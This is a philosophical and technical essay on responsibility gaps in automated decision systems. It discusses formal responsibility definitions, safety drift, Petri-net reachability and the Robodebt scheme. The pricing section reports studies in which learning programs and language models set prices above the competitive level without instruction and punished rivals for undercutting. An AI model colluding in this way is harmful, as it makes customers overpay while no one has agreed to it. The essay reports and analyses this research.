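In their example, 15 kg of a pollutant kills the fish in a river. Two factories, A and B, hold 20 kg each, so either can kill the fish alone. They decide at the same moment whether to dump it. A could have kept its waste, but B might still have dumped, so A had no action that was certain to save the fish. The same is true of B. Neither factory is therefore responsible for the dead fish, whether A dumps, B dumps, or both do.

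In the next case, A decides first, and B knows what A did before deciding. If A does not dump and B does, B is responsible, because B could then have made sure that the fish lived. If A dumps, the fish die whatever B does, so B is not responsible. A is not responsible either, because even if A had not dumped, B could still have killed the fish. Taking turns therefore reduces the number of outcomes in the void, where no one is responsible, from three to two.

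Jiang and Naumov fill the rest of the void with second-order responsibility, which is responsibility for the fact that no one is responsible. If A had not dumped, B would have been responsible for any fish deaths. A could have guaranteed this but dumped anyway, so A is second-order responsible. This does not work when the factories act at the same time. If A had not dumped, B might still have done so, and that outcome is also part of the void. Neither factory could have guaranteed avoiding it.

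| Who dumps | Both act at once: responsible | Both act at once: second-order responsible | A acts first: responsible | A acts first: second-order responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | No one | No one | No one | A |
| Only B | No one | No one | B | Not needed |
| Both | No one | No one | No one | A |

The top row casts doubt on the definition. A has poisoned a river and B has done nothing, yet under the definition A is not responsible, because B might have poisoned it too. No court would accept this as a defence. The definition requires that an agent could have guaranteed a good outcome, which is much more than the control condition usually requires. Under Braham and van Hees's conditions, A is responsible because it chose to dump its waste, the waste killed the fish, and it could have kept the waste.

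The strict definition can also pick out the wrong person. *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) describes how Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light and a lorry hit his car from behind. By the paper's definition, the uncle was responsible because he would have avoided the collision by driving on, and the lorry driver was not because he could no longer stop. Jiang and Naumov accept this verdict and add that the uncle, a nuclear physicist, must have known about the lorry's inertia. But the definition considers only the last few seconds, so it leaves out any earlier carelessness, such as following too closely.

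Second-order responsibility holds up better against these objections because it describes a real kind of failure. In Jiang and Naumov's example, a conference paper goes unreviewed because the chair never assigned it to anyone. The chair is responsible for leaving the paper without a reviewer, though the chair did not neglect the review itself.

In the case of the delayed ambulance, the strict definition produces a responsibility void, because the controller and the app were filling the avenue at the same time and neither the engineers nor the app company alone could have been sure of preventing the jam. The manager, however, is second-order responsible, because if he had kept an operator, the operator could have cleared the route and would have been responsible for not doing so. Whether the manager is also culpable depends on what he should have known, which the definition does not consider.

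### What a fixed order can and cannot repair

If responsibility voids arise because agents act at once, an obvious remedy is to make them act in turn. Jiang and Naumov point out that traffic law already does this. Give-way signs and the priority-to-the-right rule determine which driver must decide first, so after a crash it is clear who could have avoided it.

Their second paper shows that the order in which people choose affects who is responsible. Ann, Bob and Charles enter a dance competition that requires a man and a woman from each team to appear in the same colour. They choose separately and turn up in red, white and blue. No one could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible for the disqualification. If Ann chooses first, then Bob, then Charles, either man can match her, and if neither does, both are responsible. Jiang and Naumov call this diffusion of responsibility and regard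 it as a defect because each person can leave the task to the other and blame the other afterwards. If Ann chooses last, she alone can guarantee a match, so she alone is responsible if there is none.

Some decisions can leave no one responsible under the strict definition, whatever order the agents act in. In many American states, a prisoner on death row escapes execution only if both a clemency board and the governor agree. If the board refuses, the governor cannot overrule it and so is not responsible. The board is not responsible either, because the governor might have refused anyway. The same problem arises if the governor decides first. When the board decides first and refuses, however, it has second-order responsibility, because supporting clemency would have left the governor with the final decision and the responsibility for it.

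Jiang and Naumov prove that if $n$ agents each act once in a fixed order, and there was some way to avoid the harm, then someone is responsible at some order no higher than $n$. With three factories of 20 kg each, for example, A may be third-order responsible, which means A is responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible for the responsibility gap. It is much less clear what A then deserves. Failing to assign a reviewer is a recognisable fault, but hardly anyone has a settled view about third-order responsibility.

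It is also hard to find out in advance whether a procedure contains a void. To rule one out, an analyst has to show that *for every* harmful combination of actions *there is* an agent with an action that would have prevented the harm *for every* later choice by the others. Computer scientists rank such problems by how many times "for every" and "there is" alternate. Jiang and Naumov show that detecting voids is as hard as any problem with three alternating layers ($\Pi_3$-complete). Checking for diffusion takes two layers ($\Pi_2$-complete). Checking that a procedure is free of both defects also takes only two, so it is easier than checking for voids alone. If responsibility up to order $d$ counts as closing the void, the check takes $2d+1$ layers.

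These results concern the worst case as the number of agents grows, and people can still check a small committee by hand. Three members with a yes-or-no choice produce eight combinations, while thirty produce more than a billion. Jiang and Naumov conclude that designers cannot rely on generating procedures and testing them until one passes. They also assume that each agent acts once, in a known sequence. In a closed loop, agents act repeatedly and often at the same time, so the guarantee that someone is responsible at some order does not carry over directly. In 2024, Shi proved a similar guarantee for games in which an agent may move many times, but the order may have to be nearly as high as the number of ways the game can end.

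### Responsibility by degrees

The void in the two-factory example depends on treating responsibility as all or nothing. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, a paper published in 2004, measure it on a scale from 0 to 1. They take an agent that was a cause of an outcome and count how many other facts would have to change before the outcome depended on that agent alone. If the smallest such number is $k$, the agent's degree of responsibility is

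$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No single voter could have changed the result. But if five of them had voted for the opponent, the score would have been 6 to 5, and each remaining vote for the winner would have been decisive. So $k$ is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. In a vote of 6 to 5, every voter on the winning side is already decisive, so $k$ is 0 and each has degree 1. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) gives both figures.

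This measure leaves no void in the factory example. If only A dumps, A has degree 1 and B has degree 0. If both dump at once, each has degree 1/2, because one change (the other factory holding back) would make the outcome depend on it. In Pettit's committee, each question passed by two votes to one, so every vote in favour was decisive and has degree 1. Chockler and Halpern's measure depends on what would have happened given what the others actually did, or something close to it. Unlike Jiang and Naumov's definition, it does not require an agent to prepare for everything the others might have done.

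Because the degrees add up to different totals, 6 in the close vote and 11/6 in the unanimous one, nobody could use them to divide compensation without further rules. They also don't track power. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* considers one voter who controls 1,000 votes and another who controls one. If the first voter is allowed to split the votes, the second still has a degree of 1/2, because an even split would make the single vote decisive. In very large groups, the degrees also shrink towards zero. After a vote of 1,001 to 0, each voter has a degree of 1/501, which may measure influence accurately but won't satisfy people who want to hold a particular person responsible.

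Chockler and Halpern account for knowledge separately, with a measure called degree of *blame*, which is the degree of responsibility a person should have expected to have, given the information they had or ought to have had. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds live bullets, but none of them knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has degree of responsibility 1 and the others 0, but each has degree of blame 1/10. Chockler and Halpern say that neither measure settles who is morally responsible, because both leave out intentions and the alternatives that were open to the agent. The measures still undermine the inference from "no single person could have changed the result" to "no single person is responsible for it".

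### Prices that nobody agreed on

Pricing software provides a real-world test of this view. In many markets, each seller uses a program that tracks rivals' prices and adjusts the seller's own. If the programs learn to keep prices high, customers pay too much, even though the sellers have never spoken to one another.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used simulations to show that simple reinforcement-learning programs can learn to collude when setting prices. The simulated markets usually had two sellers. The programs started with no information about the market and could communicate only through their prices. Their profits typically ended up most of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both then returned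 to high prices over several rounds. The programs had learned to punish undercutting, much as members of a cartel do. However, this took a very large number of rounds in a market that hardly changed, so it was uncertain whether real sellers would see the same effect.

Language models weaken that reassurance because they are already trained when they start setting prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, first circulated in 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models such as GPT-4 set prices in a similar market. The models soon charged more than the competitive price, though nobody had told them to collude. Wording that might appear in an ordinary business memo affected the prices, which were higher when the instructions warned against undermining profits than when they mentioned that undercutting a rival sells more.

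This only seems to be what Floridi describes, with each seller doing something permissible and the customers ending up worse off. Each seller controls its own price, even though it cannot guarantee a competitive market because its rivals might keep their prices high. A shop that overcharges a customer cannot excuse itself by saying that the shop next door would have done the same. The sellers also have some of the knowledge that culpability requires, and more of it since economists published these results. A company can test its software against copies of itself before using it.

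The sellers broke no rule. American antitrust law forbids competitors to agree on prices, but a firm that decides independently to charge a high price usually breaks no law. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), a federal appeals court held that the licences under which hotels on the Las Vegas Strip used the same pricing software did not themselves restrain trade. A California law in force since January 2026 prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, but it does not obviously cover rivals whose separate programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement.

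Pricing is therefore weak evidence for a responsibility void in the sense of no one having control. Legislators could require sellers to test their software, or make them liable for its effects, without first finding a culprit. Until legislators act, or people come to regard using pricing software unsupervised as careless, sellers can cause the harm without doing anything that the law or common opinion treats as wrong.

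### Holding the group responsible

Pettit and Christian List respond to voids by blaming the group. In their view, an organisation such as a company or a committee can be an agent in its own right if it has procedures for forming judgements and acting on them. Pettit's committee faced an important choice, could weigh the evidence, and controlled what it did, so it can be responsible even if no member is. As Braham and van Hees explain, Pettit also worries that people could otherwise organise themselves to profit from a harm while none of them had to answer for it.

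List extended the idea to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that companies and AI systems are both non-human agents that pursue goals, and that AI systems might one day qualify as responsible agents, as he thinks companies already can. He suggests that regulators should allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if they can function as moral agents or if someone has arranged to take on the liability. Sparrow's objection about punishment applies to both companies and AI systems. A company can lose money or its licence, but it does not suffer, and the people who bear the loss may be shareholders and staff who had no part in the decision.

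Braham and van Hees also object that it is far from clear what it means for a group to exist over and above its members. They add that if responsibility passes to members simply because they belong to the group, people are held responsible for one another's acts regardless of what each of them did. This second objection has less force against Pettit, who keeps the group's responsibility separate from its members'. But that separation leaves open what a victim gains if a company is guilty and every person in it is innocent.

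The idea works best for organisations with a constitution, a budget and someone who responds on their behalf. As groups, the herders, rival hotels and drivers in a traffic jam have none of these. They have no common procedure for making decisions, so there is no group agent to hold responsible. Closed-loop systems often connect parties like these, who may have no contract with one another and may not even know that the others exist.

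Formal work can define a group without requiring an organisation. The usual method, as Jiang and Naumov describe it, is to blame the smallest set of agents that could have prevented the harm by coordinating. Suppose three factories with 20 kg each act in the order A, B, C. A holds back, but B and C dump theirs. B and C could have saved the fish together, so they are responsible as a group. Jiang and Naumov object that B and C can each blame the other. They prefer to call B second-order responsible, because if B had held back, C would have had the power to save the fish and the responsibility for doing so.

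*Using Feasible Action-Space Reduction by Groups to fill Causal Responsibility Gaps* (George, Guenov and colleagues, 2026) measures the causal influence of such loose groups on a grid where pedestrians and a robot cross paths. It compares the number of moves one pedestrian still has with the number she would have if certain others had stood still. In one scene, the robot and another pedestrian block the same moves. If only one of them had stood still, she would have had no more moves, so neither counts as a cause alone. If both had stood still, she would have had two more. The measure detects an influence that an individual count misses, but a robot and a passer-by do not form a body that could apologise, pay or change its policy. The result also depends on using standing still as the baseline, which is a judgement about how people ought to behave.

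The philosopher Virginia Held proposed in 1970 that even a random collection of people may be responsible for failing to organise when it is obvious that they should. Passengers who watch one man attack another, when a few of them could easily restrain the attacker together, cannot excuse themselves by saying that they were not a group. This extends group responsibility beyond formal organisations, but only to emergencies that everyone present can see. It also involves individual responsibility, because strangers organise only if someone speaks first, and each passenger could have done that.

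## The view that responsibility is lost gradually as a system runs

The arguments about learning machines and about many agents both concern what people could know or do around the time of the harm. A third explanation starts much earlier, when the system begins to run. On this view, people can answer for the system at first but lose that ability through a series of changes that each look sensible. The idea of responsibility erosion grew out of research on accidents in power stations, ships and rockets, none of which involved a learning machine.

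### Drift in safety research

The sociologist Charles Perrow began *Normal Accidents* (1984) with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve had stuck open and was letting out cooling water. The operators thought it had closed because of a light on the control panel, which showed only that the panel had sent the signal to close. Perrow thought blaming the operators was a mistake. He argued that in a plant whose parts affect one another in unexpected ways, and where trouble spreads faster than people can understand it, small faults will sooner or later combine into an accident. He called such accidents normal because they come from the way the plant is built.

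Perrow's plants are dangerous from the day they open, but Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, explained in 1997 how a safe organisation can become dangerous. Managers look for savings, and staff look for easier ways to do the work. Both push the organisation towards the limit of safe operation, which is much harder to see than costs or workload. One of his examples was the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The people in charge of the ship's design, cargo, timetable and port had each tried to improve their own part of the operation, and none could see how their decisions would combine.

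The sociologist Diane Vaughan showed in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the limit of acceptable risk can move. On several space shuttle flights, hot gas damaged the rubber seals in the booster rockets, something the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle came home safely, engineers classed the damage as an acceptable risk and judged later damage against that new standard. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. In January 1986, a seal failed on a cold morning and seven astronauts died. She found that the managers who approved the launch had largely followed NASA's rules.

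Sidney Dekker made the general case in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his examples is Alaska Airlines flight 261, which crashed in 2000, killing 88 people, after a poorly greased screw in the tail wore out. The airline greased the screw every 500 flight hours in 1987 and, after four extensions, about every 2,550 hours by 1996. Anyone who compared a new interval only with the previous one saw a moderate change and a good safety record.

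These studies start from a disaster and work backwards, so they can't show how often drift leads to disaster. Most organisations that cut costs never have a catastrophe, and some tighten their rules again. In the 1980s, researchers at Berkeley studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control centres that kept accidents rare for years, partly by letting junior staff halt an operation. Drift is therefore a tendency that people can resist. It also doesn't follow from drift that no one is to blame. Perrow thought the real issue was the power of a few people to impose risks on many others.

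### The Social Responsibility Stack

Otman Basir, an engineer at the University of Waterloo, argues that AI systems in closed loops drift in much the same way. *The Social Responsibility Stack*, which he published in December 2025, proposes six layers of control to prevent it. Applied to the city's traffic signals, they might look like this:

| Layer | Task | Possible use in the city |
|---|---|---|
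| Value grounding | Turn a value into a limit that someone can measure | Require that an ambulance can always get through |
| Impact modelling | Trace how the system changes people and organisations | Notice that trouble-free months encourage managers to cut operators |
| Design-time safeguards | Build limits into the system | Cap how far retraining can lengthen a green phase |
| Behavioural feedback | Show users when they rely on the system too much | Display the date when an operator last cleared a route by hand |
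| Continuous auditing | Track indicators and raise an alarm | Report each month how many operators are on duty |
| Governance | Decide on the limits and on who may change them | Require a board's approval for each staffing cut |

Basir gives the governance layer to a board that approves the limits and decides how much risk is acceptable. A council of people affected by the system advises it, and a separate officer handles appeals. His main worked example is a program that helps an emergency room decide which patients to see first. One of its indicators is "autonomy preservation":

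$$A_p = 1 - \frac{N_{\text{auto}}}{N_{\text{total}}}$$

Here $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of decisions and $N_{\text{auto}}$ is the number made without meaningful human review or any real chance to override or contest them. In the example, $A_p$ must stay at 0.8 or above. When it falls lower and the program's error rates for different groups of patients have also drifted, the board orders a partial return to an earlier version and sends more uncertain cases to staff. The figures are illustrative, and Basir reports no hospital trial.

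This indicator might not have helped the city. If one operator on duty counts as a real chance to override the signals, $A_p$ stays at 1 through the first two staffing cuts and drops to 0, setting off the alarm, only after the third, when the last operator has gone. Basir's separate measure of how much users rely on a system might do better, since he wants an alarm when reliance rises too fast. But his formula for reliance depends only on the system's stated confidence, the clarity of its explanations and the influence of its interface. It has no term for a long record without accidents, which made people relax in Vaughan's and Dekker's cases.

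The stack also reacts late by design, because Basir has the controls step in after an indicator crosses its limit. He explicitly does not claim a formal guarantee that the system will stay within its limits. The board's strongest remedy is to restore an earlier version. A city could restore last year's signal timings in an afternoon, but rehiring operators who had found other jobs would be harder.

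### Keeping forbidden states out of reach

In January 2026, Basir adopted a stricter standard, under which a system counts as responsible only if no permitted sequence of steps can take it into a forbidden state. He defines this condition precisely using diagrams called Petri nets.

A Petri net has places, which hold tokens, and transitions, which stand for events. A transition can fire when every place that feeds it holds enough tokens. Firing removes those tokens and adds tokens to the places that the transition feeds. In a net for a coffee machine, the transition "pour" might take one token from "coins" and one from "empty cups" and add one to "full cups". The number of tokens in each place at a given moment is called a marking. If $\mathcal{N}$ is the net, $M_0$ its starting marking and $\mathcal{M}_{\text{bad}}$ the set of forbidden markings, Basir's definition of a responsible system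 is

$$\operatorname{Reach}(\mathcal{N}, M_0) \cap \mathcal{M}_{\text{bad}} = \emptyset$$

This means that the net cannot reach a forbidden marking from its start. Basir chose Petri nets because their tokens can record how often something has happened and several transitions can be ready to fire at once. He accepts that other formal methods could work if they handle repetition and concurrency equally well.

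Under this scheme, the layers of the stack become parts of the net. Values become forbidden markings, safeguards become conditions on when a transition may fire, auditing becomes a set of counters that show how close the net is to a forbidden marking, and governance becomes the authority to change the net.

One of Basir's examples is city traffic control. The places in this example include the queues at junctions, the city's reliance on the controller, and the capacity to give emergency vehicles priority. A marking is forbidden if it combines long queues, heavy reliance and too little emergency capacity. As the controller performs well, the city relies on it more and reduces manual oversight. The controller then retrains on traffic it has shaped, and the cycle repeats.

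His other detailed example is a public agency that scores people for risk, for instance to pick out welfare claims for investigation. Officially, the score is only advice to the caseworker. But deferring to it is quicker and, once supervisors treat it as normal, safer for the caseworker's career. Caseworkers override the score less often, the agency moves review staff to other work, and claimants find it harder to appeal. The agency also uses earlier scores to choose whom to investigate, so those scores shape the records used to train the next version. The score may be getting more accurate all this time, but claimants end up with a formal right of appeal that they can no longer use.

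Both stories are believable, but neither net can be run. Basir gives no starting token counts, limit values or data, so nobody can work out whether the forbidden markings are reachable. The loop he prints for the traffic net also has an arrow from the event "reduce manual oversight" to the place for emergency capacity. Under the usual rules, an arrow from an event to a place adds tokens, so reducing oversight would increase the capacity he wants it to reduce.

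### A worked net for the ambulance

A much smaller net shows what the method can do. It has two places: operators, which starts with 3 tokens, and reliance, which starts with 0. It also has two transitions:

- "Defer" adds one reliance token. It stands for a period in which the operators leave the controller alone and nothing goes wrong.
- "Cut" removes two reliance tokens and one operator. It stands for a manager who takes two such periods as grounds for dismissing someone.

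The arrows here carry numbers, since a cut takes two reliance tokens at once. Textbook nets allow this, although Basir's definition leaves it out. The forbidden markings are those with zero operators. If each pair gives the operators first and reliance second, one permitted sequence runs

$$(3,0)\to(3,1)\to(3,2)\to(2,0)\to(2,1)\to(2,2)\to(1,0)\to(1,1)\to(1,2)\to(0,0)$$

The net can reach zero operators in nine permitted steps, and no fewer. After $d$ deferrals and $c$ cuts, it has $3-c$ operators and $d-2c$ reliance tokens. Reaching zero operators therefore takes three cuts, which use up six reliance tokens and so require at least six deferrals.

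If the "cut" rule is changed to require two operators and put one back, it still removes one operator overall but can no longer fire when only one is left. The net starts with three operators. "Defer" doesn't change the number of operators, and "cut" can fire only when there are at least two, so it leaves at least one. Therefore no sequence of steps, however long, leads from a marking with at least one operator to a marking with none.

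The proof covers every reachable marking of the net, which testing could not do because reliance can grow without limit, making the number of markings infinite. The proof also holds regardless of how well the controller performs, whereas the manager's decisions depended almost entirely on the controller's performance.

Larger nets are much harder to check. Jérôme Leroux, and separately Wojciech Czerwiński and Łukasz Orlikowski, proved in 2021 that deciding whether a Petri net can reach a given marking may take work that grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Basir's safeguards also include inhibitor arcs, which let a transition fire only when a particular place is empty. No general method can determine what every net with two inhibitor arcs and unlimited tokens can reach. Engineers can avoid the problem by capping the number of tokens or keeping the net simple, but the model then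 leaves out more of the city.

Even the small net leaves out a good deal. A token doesn't show whether the operator is away, or has forgotten how to clear a route after a year without doing it. The jam could also form too quickly for anyone to clear. The proof guarantees only that someone is employed who could try to clear it.

On the erosion view, the failure in the delayed ambulance case lay in the rules that let the city remove its last operator, well before the evening the patient died. An inquiry based on this view would focus on whoever could have set a minimum number of operators.

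### What the definition leaves out

Basir's Theorem 1 states that responsibility in closed-loop AI systems is equivalent to "invariance" of the set of permitted markings. If this means that the system starts in that set and never leaves it, the theorem nearly restates the definition, and the proof sketch adds little. Control engineers usually mean something stronger, that no marking in the set leads out of it, including markings the system would never reach. Under that reading, the theorem is false, as deleting "defer" from the original ambulance net shows. Nothing can then happen, so the city keeps its three operators and the system is responsible by Basir's definition. Yet the marking with one operator and two reliance tokens is permitted, and a cut would lead from it to zero operators.

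An engineer could easily repair the theorem, but choosing what to forbid is harder. The net in the worked example protects ambulances only because someone decided that having zero operators was unacceptable. A city council worried about exhaust fumes might have forbidden long queues instead, and its engineers could then have proved the system responsible even as it lost its last operator. Basir reasonably leaves these choices to the governance layer, so people have to settle the moral question before they can apply the mathematics.

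Those people can also change their minds. Basir assumes that the permitted region stays fixed while the system drifts towards its edge. In Vaughan's and Dekker's cases, people with the authority to move the edge did so. NASA's engineers reclassified the damage to the seals, and the airline extended its maintenance intervals with the regulator's approval. After three years without an incident, a board in the city could likewise follow proper procedure and lower the minimum from one operator to none. The proof would then no longer apply. Because Basir allows the board to change the permitted region, his method moves the danger of drift from the controller to the board without removing it.

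Culpability, accountability and liability belong to people and institutions, whereas Basir uses "responsible" to describe a system, much as "watertight" describes a boat. With the repaired rule, the city's system is responsible in his sense even if the remaining operator watches the avenue fill up and does nothing, though the operator may well be culpable. Under the original rule, the system is irresponsible from the start, even if no manager ever cuts a post and nobody comes to harm. The patient's family therefore cannot use a proof about the net to determine whom to blame.

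Basir could answer that reachability can help to preserve responsibility even though it does not define it, because keeping certain states out of reach protects the conditions that blame depends on. As long as the city keeps an operator who can clear a route, at least one person can meet the control condition, and the gap comes from losing such people. Jiang and Naumov's second-order responsibility has the same structure, since the manager in the ambulance case removed the person who would have been responsible.

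This is a good defence of the method, though it covers only half of what culpability requires. The operator must also understand what he sees, and no count of operators can ensure that. The defence also gives the net a more modest purpose than Basir claims. The net is useful mainly for finding, before anything goes wrong, the decision after which nobody will be able to step in. Someone then has to make that decision openly and can answer for it.

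### Robodebt

Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, is a real case to compare with these models. It was automated but did not learn, and its formula was simple. A computer at the Department of Human Services took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it evenly among the 26 fortnights of the year, and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher and the person could not show that it was wrong, the department demanded money back.

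The method fails for anyone whose income varies. Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly reports no income while she claims benefits. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so the computer would count A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight for which she received benefits. An opinion piece by Jones, in *Fearful and forceless*, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against 433,000 people between 2015 and 2019.

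Much of the scheme's history looks like drift. Officials had long averaged incomes by hand as a last resort. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), two officials honestly believed that automatic averaging was no different in principle from doing it by hand. The scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and then expanded. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that it faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The department improved the process and carried on. In April 2017 the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The government did not stop raising debts on averages alone until November 2019, two months after its Solicitor-General advised that parts of the method did not comply with the law.

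Most of the work between Robodebt's first notice and its last was routine, with staff matching records, sending letters and collecting payments. Removing human judgement from the process was also an ordinary efficiency measure, like the city's staffing cuts. If gradual erosion by itself left no one responsible, Robodebt should be a good example.

Yet the royal commission that investigated the scheme found people to hold responsible. It held 303 hours of hearings with 115 witnesses, according to The New Daily (2023), and reported in July 2023. Its head, Catherine Holmes, said she had found "venality, incompetence and cowardice", as QLS Proctor reported. She concluded that the scheme was flawed from the outset. In 2014 the Department of Social Services, which was in charge of welfare policy, had received legal advice that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal sent to the Cabinet in March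 2015 mentioned neither the averaging nor the legal problem.

The unlawful element was there before the first step, and someone had pointed it out. In Basir's agency, by contrast, every step is acceptable and only the accumulation is not. In Australia, the erosion consisted of a series of lost chances to stop. In a sealed chapter, Holmes referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including former prime minister Scott Morrison, who had been the minister for social services in 2015. According to Canberra Daily's *Revealed secret robodebt scandal report made public*, the police, the public service commission and heads of departments also received allegations to investigate.

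### What followed the royal commission

In June 2024 the anti-corruption commission refused to investigate, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could neither punish anyone nor compensate victims, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won’t pursue Robodebt referrals* reports. Its inspector later found that its head had mishandled a conflict of interest. After an independent reconsideration, described in Mondaq's *The NACC confirms investigation of 6 referrals from the Robodebt Scheme*, the commission reversed its decision and began investigating in April 2025. The public service commission had already found, in September 2024, that twelve current and former officials, including two former heads of the Department of Human Services, had breached the service's code of conduct.

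In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission published its finding that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. It found that Mark Withnell, a manager at the Department of Human Services, had intentionally misled officials of the other department in 2015 by telling them that the scheme would not involve averaging, and that Serena Wilson, a senior official in that department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corruption but stressed that serious maladministration often does not meet the legal definition of corruption.

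The NACC did not refer either official for prosecution, because a criminal court could not use their key admissions. Monash Lens' *NACC investigation into Robodebt reveals public service corruption* explains that investigators can compel a witness to answer, but prosecutors may not then use those answers against the witness. ACOSS (2026), which represents welfare organisations, said the outcome would be devastating for the victims. The victims have had money back. The government settled a class action in 2020 for A$1.2 billion, according to The New Daily, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

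The finding on Morrison shows how ordinary working conditions can reduce what a person can fairly be expected to know. The royal commission had referred him on the ground that he knowingly allowed the Cabinet to be misled, but the anti-corruption commission found that he had no reason to suspect that it was being misled. The scheme was one of 51 proposals from his portfolio in that year's budget. Ministers worked from summaries, in meetings that lasted four to six hours, and officials had certified that no change in the law was needed.

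Bernard Murphy, the judge who approved the class action settlement in 2021, held that ministers and senior officials should have known that averaging was an unreliable basis for raising debts, but he saw little evidence that they actually knew the scheme was unlawful. People can be culpable for such ignorance, but it did not meet the anti-corruption commission's test, which was dishonesty.

Robodebt therefore counts against the idea that erosion leaves nobody responsible, although it took a royal commission with the power to compel evidence to find out who was responsible. Basir's method seems better as a way to prevent such schemes than as a theory of responsibility. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on the question go to the Cabinet with it. In a Petri net,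 the requirement to include legal advice would be a transition that cannot fire until a token for the advice arrives. The government had put these rules into force by February 2026. They would have made the omission in 2015 much harder. But Withnell misled the officials whose job was to check the proposal, and legal advice based on a false description of the scheme would still have satisfied the rule.

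## The view that someone is always responsible

Investigators could hold people responsible for Robodebt partly because two officials had misled others. Philosophers who deny that AI creates responsibility gaps think someone is usually responsible even if nobody lied and nobody could have predicted what the machine would do. Some mean that this person is to blame, and some that the person has a duty to explain. Others think the debate about responsibility distracts people from a lack of control. Most accept that some harms are accidents for which nobody is to blame.

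### Negligence and delegation

Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer argued in 2017 that people already have the concepts they need to assign responsibility for autonomous systems. They sorted the arguments for responsibility gaps into two kinds. Arguments about causes start from the idea that technology involves people in events in ways that everyday thinking about responsibility does not cover. Arguments about knowledge start from the idea that nobody can know enough about such systems to answer for them. The three philosophers replied that everyday thinking already includes negligence and delegation. A builder who leaves a ladder against a school wall over the weekend is negligent even though he does not know which child will climb it. A shopkeeper who leaves a trainee in charge of the till is still responsible for having chosen him.

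*Responsibility Before Freedom* (Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke, 2023) reports that Köhler later compared autonomous machines to trained dogs. A handler is responsible for how he uses his dog, but if he used it responsibly and it still bit someone, the bite was an accident.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, think that philosophers who claim there is a responsibility gap have usually overlooked one of two possibilities. Blame may not be fitting, because everyone had a good excuse or justification. Or someone may be indirectly to blame, like a driver who was too drunk to control his car when it crashed but could have left it at home while he was sober.

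*Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) similarly traces responsibility back through delegation. In one of Porter's invented cases, a care home uses a robot that helps residents stand up and adapts to each person's preferences. When a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, the robot pulls so hard that it wrenches his shoulders and wrists. Nobody could have predicted that pull, but Porter attributes the injury to the person who put the robot to work and to those who designed and approved it, because they chose to let it act for them.

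Porter treats whether these people are also to blame as a separate question. They are to blame if they were negligent, but they may be to blame even if they carefully estimated how likely and how severe an injury would be. In her view, they should also have considered moral values and had a purpose good enough to justify the risk. Sparing care workers from heavy lifting is probably a good enough purpose, but amusing visitors with a robot that did the same job would not be.

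Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke reach a similar view through an argument about rights. A society lets people act freely on condition that they respect the same freedom in others and accept blame when they don't. A machine cannot meet this condition, so it can act only under its user's right to act, and the user is responsible for what it does. This makes it easy to tell who is responsible when a machine has one user who chose it for their own purposes. The argument is less helpful for a city's traffic signals, which thousands of people use and only a few control.

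### Control over a risk

Matthias and Sparrow could object that delegation is the moment when people lose control. Johannes Himmelreich answered this objection in 2019 with the example of a military commander who sends out an autonomous weapon. As Oimann and Tollon explain, he accepts that responsibility depends on control but argues that the commander controls the risk of harm, even if she doesn't control a particular harm.

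Under his quite demanding definition, a commander controls an outcome if she could give an order such that the outcome would occur in every relevantly similar situation where she gave it, and in none where she did not. Suppose she orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone bombs one truck, but in a slightly different situation it would have bombed another truck or none. She therefore did not control whether it bombed this truck, but she did control whether any trucks were in danger, because without her order the drone would have stayed on the ground.

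Himmelreich sets out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true:

- The commander had no control over this bombing.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for this bombing.

Philosophers have rejected each of these claims. Some use a weaker definition of control, and others hold that people can be responsible for results they did not control. Himmelreich rejects the third claim. In his view, the commander is responsible for putting people at risk, and this explains most of what others mean when they hold her responsible for the bombing. He compares her to a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two captives at random. The killer cannot choose which captive dies, but nobody would accept that as an excuse.

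However, the killer makes a death certain, whereas the commander makes a wrongful death possible. She is more like the leader of a mountain rescue team in another of Himmelreich's examples, who knowingly sends rangers into danger to reach an injured climber. The climber and one ranger die. The leader has to justify her decision to the families, but whether she is to blame depends on what she knew and how carefully she decided. Himmelreich's argument therefore shows that the commander must justify her decision despite her lack of control, but not that she deserves blame.

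### Foreseeing the kind of harm

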